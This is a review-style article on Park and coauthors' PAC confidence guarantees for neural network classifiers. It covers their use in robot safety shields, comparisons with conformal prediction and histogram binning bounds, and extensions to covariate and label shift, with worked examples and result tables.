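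Each run must start in a recoverable state, and once the robot brakes, it can't return to the learned policy. The second condition is restrictive in practice because a robot that stops, waits and sets off again has started a new run, and its new starting state may not be typical of those used in calibration. If it restarts several times on the way to a goal, it has several chances to collide, and the limit ξ applies to each run separately.

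The limit also applies only to the average over starting states. If one start in ten is in a room with a glass table that the network can't detect, the robot could hit the table on every one of those runs and still satisfy ξ = 0.1.

### Later methods for certifying robots

Many later papers certified robots with conformal prediction, a method that uses calibration data to build a set containing the next outcome with a chosen probability. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that conformal prediction is the wrong tool for bounding the rate of unsafe runs. That rate is an unknown probability, like the bias of a coin, and binomial intervals such as Clopper-Pearson already estimate it.

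The counterexample has two calibration runs. The conformal method predicts "safe" unless both runs were unsafe, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right but useless. For a chosen error level E, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least E² over the calibration runs, the prediction covers the next outcome with probability at least 1 − E. If the true unsafe rate is above E, this guarantee holds only because the method predicts "safe or unsafe" often enough. In that case, a user who sees the prediction "safe" and concludes that the unsafe rate is at most E is always wrong.

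This is a fair warning about interpretation, but it doesn't quite show that conformal prediction can't yield a valid interval. Suppose the user reads "safe" as "the unsafe rate is between 0 and E" and the useless answer as "between 0 and 1". This interval contains the true rate with probability at least E², whatever that rate is, which is all a confidence interval has to do. Coppola and Mazo's other objection is stronger. The conformal theorem requires the user to fix the error level in advance, and they point to a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal that sets it from the observed data.

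Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, measured the effect of correcting this. They made the conformal guarantee hold for every possible number of failures at once, so that the user can use the observed number. They then bounded how often a simulated oscillator ends up outside a predicted region. With 1,500 test samples, the binomial bound averaged 2.26% and the conformal bound 2.80%. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.73% and 0.84%. The binomial bound is tighter and simpler, which supports Park and his coauthors' choice in 2021.

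Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use Clopper-Pearson intervals, but only for the perception network. For each true state, they count how often the network outputs each possible observation. Their shield is given the dynamics and tracks all beliefs about the current state that are consistent with the observations and the intervals. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every such belief.

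With this design, the intervals stay valid when the control policy changes, because a new policy visits different states but doesn't change the network's error rates in each state. The 2021 guarantee applies to only one learned policy, so retraining that policy requires calibrating again. However, Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee weakens with every step. In their four test systems, the probability of staying safe over H steps is guaranteed to be at least β^H, which is only 36% for β = 0.95 and 20 steps. Bound (8) doesn't weaken this way because it counts whole runs.

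On TaxiNet, a model of an aircraft that taxis using a camera, the strictest interval-based shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck, with every action blocked, in another 21.5%. A version that used point estimates instead of intervals failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. The intervals made a clear difference here, unlike in AI Habitat.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the one from *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which allows actions based on a conformal set of possible states. In that test, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while their strictest shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. That strictest shield was too slow for their two larger systems, which had 82 and 344 states, so it is far from able to handle a robot in a furnished house.

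*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a system that uses recent camera images, without a model of the dynamics, to predict the probability that a robot will be safe a given number of steps later. The system groups these predictions into bins and bounds the error in each bin, much as the 2021 paper does for a classifier's confidence. But it computes the bounds by resampling a fixed validation set, so the guarantee is relative to that set and doesn't cover the error from drawing it. A Clopper-Pearson interval for each bin would cover that error. The system gives an operator a warning with a margin of error, but it doesn't limit the share of unsafe runs.

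## Reception, and extension to changed data

Park and his coauthors posted *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* in November 2020 and last revised it in March 2021. ICLR accepted it as a poster, like most accepted papers that year (693 of 860, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2021 Venue Overview*).

One of the paper's statements about earlier work is wrong. In an appendix, Park and his coauthors write that they knew of no work with theoretical guarantees on calibrated probabilities, even without distribution shift. But in the main text they cite a 2019 guarantee by Kumar, Liang and Ma on the overall calibration error, and object only that it does not cover individual predictions. The reference list also omits a much closer precedent that appeared in June 2020.

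### An earlier guarantee for binned classifiers

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, studied histogram binning for classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1, where it estimates the share of 1s in each of K bins. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound holds for all bins at once:

|true share − measured share| ≤ √(2V ln(3K/δ)/m) + 3 ln(3K/δ)/m

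Here m is the number of examples in the bin and V is the measured variance of their labels, which is 0.09 if 90% of them are 1s. A predicted label is also either right or wrong, so the theorem applies to the confidence of a classifier with any number of classes and gives the same kind of guarantee as Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper, with different intervals.

The difference in width is large, as the table shows for the bins in the earlier worked example, with K = 20 and δ = 0.01.

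| Correct predictions | Examples in the bin | Clopper-Pearson interval | Interval from Gupta and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.992 to 1 | 0.974 to 1 |
| 45 | 50 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.20 to 1 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.97 |

Gupta and colleagues also proved that some form of binning is necessary. Park and his coauthors had adopted bins as a practical way to coarsen the problem, without proving this. Temperature scaling gives different outputs to any two inputs with different confidences, so a guarantee on its outputs would have to cover each value in a continuous range separately. By an extension of Barber's argument about single images, intervals that do this for every distribution must, for some distributions, keep an average width of at least 0.5 − α however much data accumulates, where α is the permitted failure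 rate.

Users of the Clopper-Pearson intervals must also fix the size of the calibration set in advance. Labelling more images until an interval looks narrow enough would invalidate the guarantee, because the stopping point would depend on the data. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously, so users can decide when to stop as they label. The resulting interval is much wider, roughly 0.76 to 1 for 900 correct out of 1,000.

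### Choosing the bins from the same data

Equal-width bins can be almost empty. Uniform-mass binning avoids this by placing the boundaries so that each bin gets the same number of calibration examples. The boundaries then depend on the calibration set, which seems to rule out using the same examples to measure accuracy. The 2020 proof therefore splits the set, using one part to place the boundaries and the other to measure accuracy.

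Gupta and Ramdas (2021) proved in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* that the split is unnecessary. With two bins, the boundary is the median confidence in the calibration set, and the method leaves out the example with that confidence. Given the boundary, the remaining examples on each side behave like independent draws from the part of the distribution on that side, so the number of correct predictions in each bin again follows a binomial distribution.

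Avoiding the split saves a lot of data. With ten bins, for a prediction's confidence to be within 0.1 of the true share with probability 0.9, the proof for the split version requires about 17,500 calibration examples. The new proof requires 1,500, or 2,900 if all ten bins must be right at once. Even this is more than was needed in tests on credit defaults, where about 1,000 examples were enough with the split and 500 without it.

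Gupta and Ramdas used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages that is usually looser than the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval would also work in their proof, since the examples in a bin remain independent and have the same chance of success. This would let users of the 2021 method choose equal-count bins from the calibration set itself.

In July 2021, Gupta and Ramdas described the 2020 theorem as the only distribution-free guarantee they knew of for a calibration method. Park's paper had appeared at ICLR two months earlier, so each group had apparently missed the other's work. The ICLR paper added a tighter interval and, more importantly, a way to use such intervals to limit the errors of a cascade or a robot.

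### How a change in the inputs breaks the guarantee

In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park and his coauthors stress that the guarantee does not cover either changes in the distribution of inputs or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the classifier.

Suppose 80% of the photographs in a bin show daytime scenes and 20% show night scenes. The classifier is right on 95% of the daytime photographs and 70% of the night ones, so the bin's true confidence is 90%. If 900 of 1,000 calibration examples are correct, the interval runs from 0.86 to 0.93. If the share of night photographs then rises to 60%, the bin's accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70, or 80%, well below the interval. A rise to about 35% would be enough to take it below the lower end.

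The classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of photograph. The bin's accuracy changed because the bin mixes easy and difficult inputs, which also causes the grouping loss. If every photograph in the bin were equally likely to be labeled correctly, a change in the mix wouldn't affect the bin's accuracy. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around 90%.

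Statisticians call this covariate shift: the inputs change, but the probability of each label for a given input does not. The usual correction is to give each calibration example an importance weight, which is the density of that input in the new data divided by its density in the old data. In the example, night photographs have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and daytime photographs a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Of the 1,000 calibration photographs, 760 daytime and 140 night ones were labelled correctly, so the weighted accuracy is

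(0.5 × 760 + 3 × 140) / (0.5 × 800 + 3 × 200) = 0.80

which is the bin's new accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues had also proved a guarantee for weighted bins, provided the weights are known. Their error bound is proportional to the square of the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The ratio here is 6, so the bound is 36 times as large as it would be without the shift. For estimated weights, they proved only that the error vanishes as data accumulates. Park and his coauthors also suggested weighting in the appendix of their 2021 paper, and identified the error in estimated weights as the main difficulty. Park's next paper addressed this difficulty for prediction sets.

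### From intervals back to prediction sets

Park had started with prediction sets. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, built them for an ImageNet classifier, a visual object tracker and a model of a simulated running robot. For classification, the set for an input x contains every label whose score is at least a threshold τ. The guarantee is

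P over the draw of Z [ P[ the true label is outside the set ] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where Z is the calibration set and ε is the error the user accepts. The algorithm picks the highest τ at which the number of missed labels in the calibration set is small enough. With 20,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, it allows about 1,820 misses, or 9.1%. Raising τ can only remove labels from the sets, so the search has one chance to return an unsafe threshold, as in the search for the shield's threshold.

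A prediction set lists the diagnoses that are still plausible but doesn't show a doctor how likely the leading one is. Park and his coauthors gave this as a reason for developing intervals in 2021. The guarantee for prediction sets limits the average error over all inputs, so the sets can meet it even if they often miss the correct label on low-confidence inputs. The guarantee for the 2021 intervals covers each confidence bin separately.

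### Prediction sets under covariate shift

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021), presented at ICLR in 2022, extended PAC prediction sets to data whose distribution has changed. The method requires labelled examples from the old distribution but only unlabelled ones from the new. The paper cites the earlier paper on PAC confidence predictions for its use of the Clopper-Pearson bound.

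If the weights are known, the method uses rejection sampling, which turns a sample from one distribution into a smaller sample from another. It keeps each calibration example with probability w/b, where w is the example's weight and b is the largest weight. In the day-and-night example, b = 3, so the method keeps every night photograph and one daytime photograph in six. About 333 of the 1,000 photographs remain, and 60% of those are night scenes. The remaining photographs are a random sample from the new distribution, so an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound applies.

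Park and colleagues used this step only for prediction sets, but it would also repair the interval for the bin. The classifier would label about 267 of the 333 photographs correctly, giving an interval from about 0.72 to 0.87. This interval contains the new accuracy of 80% and is a little more than twice as wide as the old one.

In practice, the user has to estimate the weights. Park and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a 25% chance of being old, the rough weight is 1/0.25 − 1, or 3. They use these rough weights only to sort the inputs into ten bins. They then count how many old and new calibration inputs fall in each bin and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each share. If a bin holds 9% to 11% of the old inputs and 19% to 21% of the new ones, its weight lies between 19/11 and 21/9, or about 1.7 and 2.3. The method assumes that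 the densities are nearly constant within a bin, and a parameter E controls how much they may vary.

The last step takes the worst case over these ranges. For a given τ, every calibration example whose true label is missing from its set gets its highest possible weight, and every other example gets its lowest, so rejection sampling is as likely as possible to keep the misses and drop the rest. The algorithm raises τ until the resulting bound exceeds ε. It allots half of δ to the weights and half to the sets.

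### Results on DomainNet and ImageNet

DomainNet contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including sketches, paintings and infographics. Park and colleagues trained and calibrated on all six styles together, then tested on each separately. They also calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on two altered versions, one with synthetic distortions such as noise and the other with adversarial changes. They set the tolerance ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.00001. The table gives the average error and the average number of labels per set over 100 trials.

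| Test data | No correction | Estimated weights without intervals | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 labels | 9.4%, 10.8 labels | 7.0%, 17.0 labels |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 | 10.5%, 26.1 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9%, 5.9 | 8.7%, 4.2 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 | 10.7%, 177.4 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| Distorted ImageNet | 12.7%, 9.3 | 9.5%, 15.9 | 6.1%, 35.8 |
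| Adversarial ImageNet | 9.0%, 5.5 | 7.4%, 7.8 | 4.9%, 13.9 |

Without a correction, the sets missed the true label of more than a third of the infographics. Weighting fixed most of this, but without intervals around the weights the error was still slightly above 10% on infographics and sketches. The full method stayed well below 10% everywhere, but even without a shift its sets were about 60% larger than the uncorrected ones.

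On infographics, the sets contained 216 of the 345 labels on average, too many to be of much use. The underlying classifier mislabelled 71% of these images, and a guarantee on the sets doesn't make it more accurate. The size of the sets makes the classifier's inaccuracy obvious, whereas a single label with a high confidence would hide it.

For the ImageNet tests, the theorem relies on a stronger assumption, that a given network representation has the same label probabilities in both datasets. The weights apply to representations because a distorted photograph may never occur among the ordinary ones, in which case its own weight would be infinite. Park and colleagues avoid this by using unlabelled examples of the new images to train the network to represent old and new images in similar ways. Checking the assumption would require labels for the new images. The training also needs examples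 of the change in advance, so the good result on adversarial images is for a known attack and is little evidence of performance against an unfamiliar one.

Covariate shift also excludes cases where labels become more or less common. During a flu epidemic, for example, the same symptoms point to flu more often than before because more patients have it. If the typical symptoms of each disease stay the same, this is label shift, and the weights are applied to labels instead of inputs. The new data have no labels, so a user has to infer the new label frequencies from the classifier's predictions and its usual mistakes. Park addressed this setting with Si, Lee, Dobriban and Bastani in *PAC prediction sets under label shift*, presented at ICLR in 2024.

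### "Hopeless" guarantees and Park's later direction

In his POSTECH lecture notes, *Trustworthy Machine Learning PAC Conformal Prediction*, Park explains why he prefers PAC guarantees to the marginal guarantees usual in conformal prediction. A marginal guarantee averages the probability of a correct set over both calibration sets and new inputs. With a 90% marginal guarantee, half of all calibration sets could give 95% coverage and the other half 85%, and a user has only one calibration set. A PAC guarantee instead limits the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives too little coverage.

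A guarantee for each individual input would be stronger still, but the notes describe it as "hopeless", citing a 2014 paper by Lei and Wasserman. This is fair if the guarantee has to be useful for every possible distribution, and it agrees with Barber's result. A compromise is to give a guarantee for each of several groups of inputs. The 2021 intervals already do this, with groups defined by confidence, and the notes end with the question of whether conformal prediction can do it too.

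The notes also attribute the PAC guarantee for prediction sets more carefully than the 2021 appendix does. They credit Vovk with the original proof and describe Park's 2020 paper as interpreting it in terms of learning theory.

Much of Park's later work concerns language models. A language model can write any number of different answers, so listing every plausible one is impractical. Selective generation instead lets the model decline to answer when it is too uncertain, much as the shield stops the robot. Park and three coauthors published *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. TRAQ, published the same year by the same four researchers as the 2021 paper, applies conformal prediction to systems that look up documents before answering a question.

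Park has been an assistant professor at POSTECH since August 2023. He lists his research interests as AI alignment and trustworthy AI, with applications including computer security and robotics. In August 2025, his follow-up *Online Selective Generation* was a finalist for a best paper award in South Korea, and his team, Team Atlanta, won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. His website also lists projects on attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses, the safety of physical AI systems and the foundations of AI alignment.
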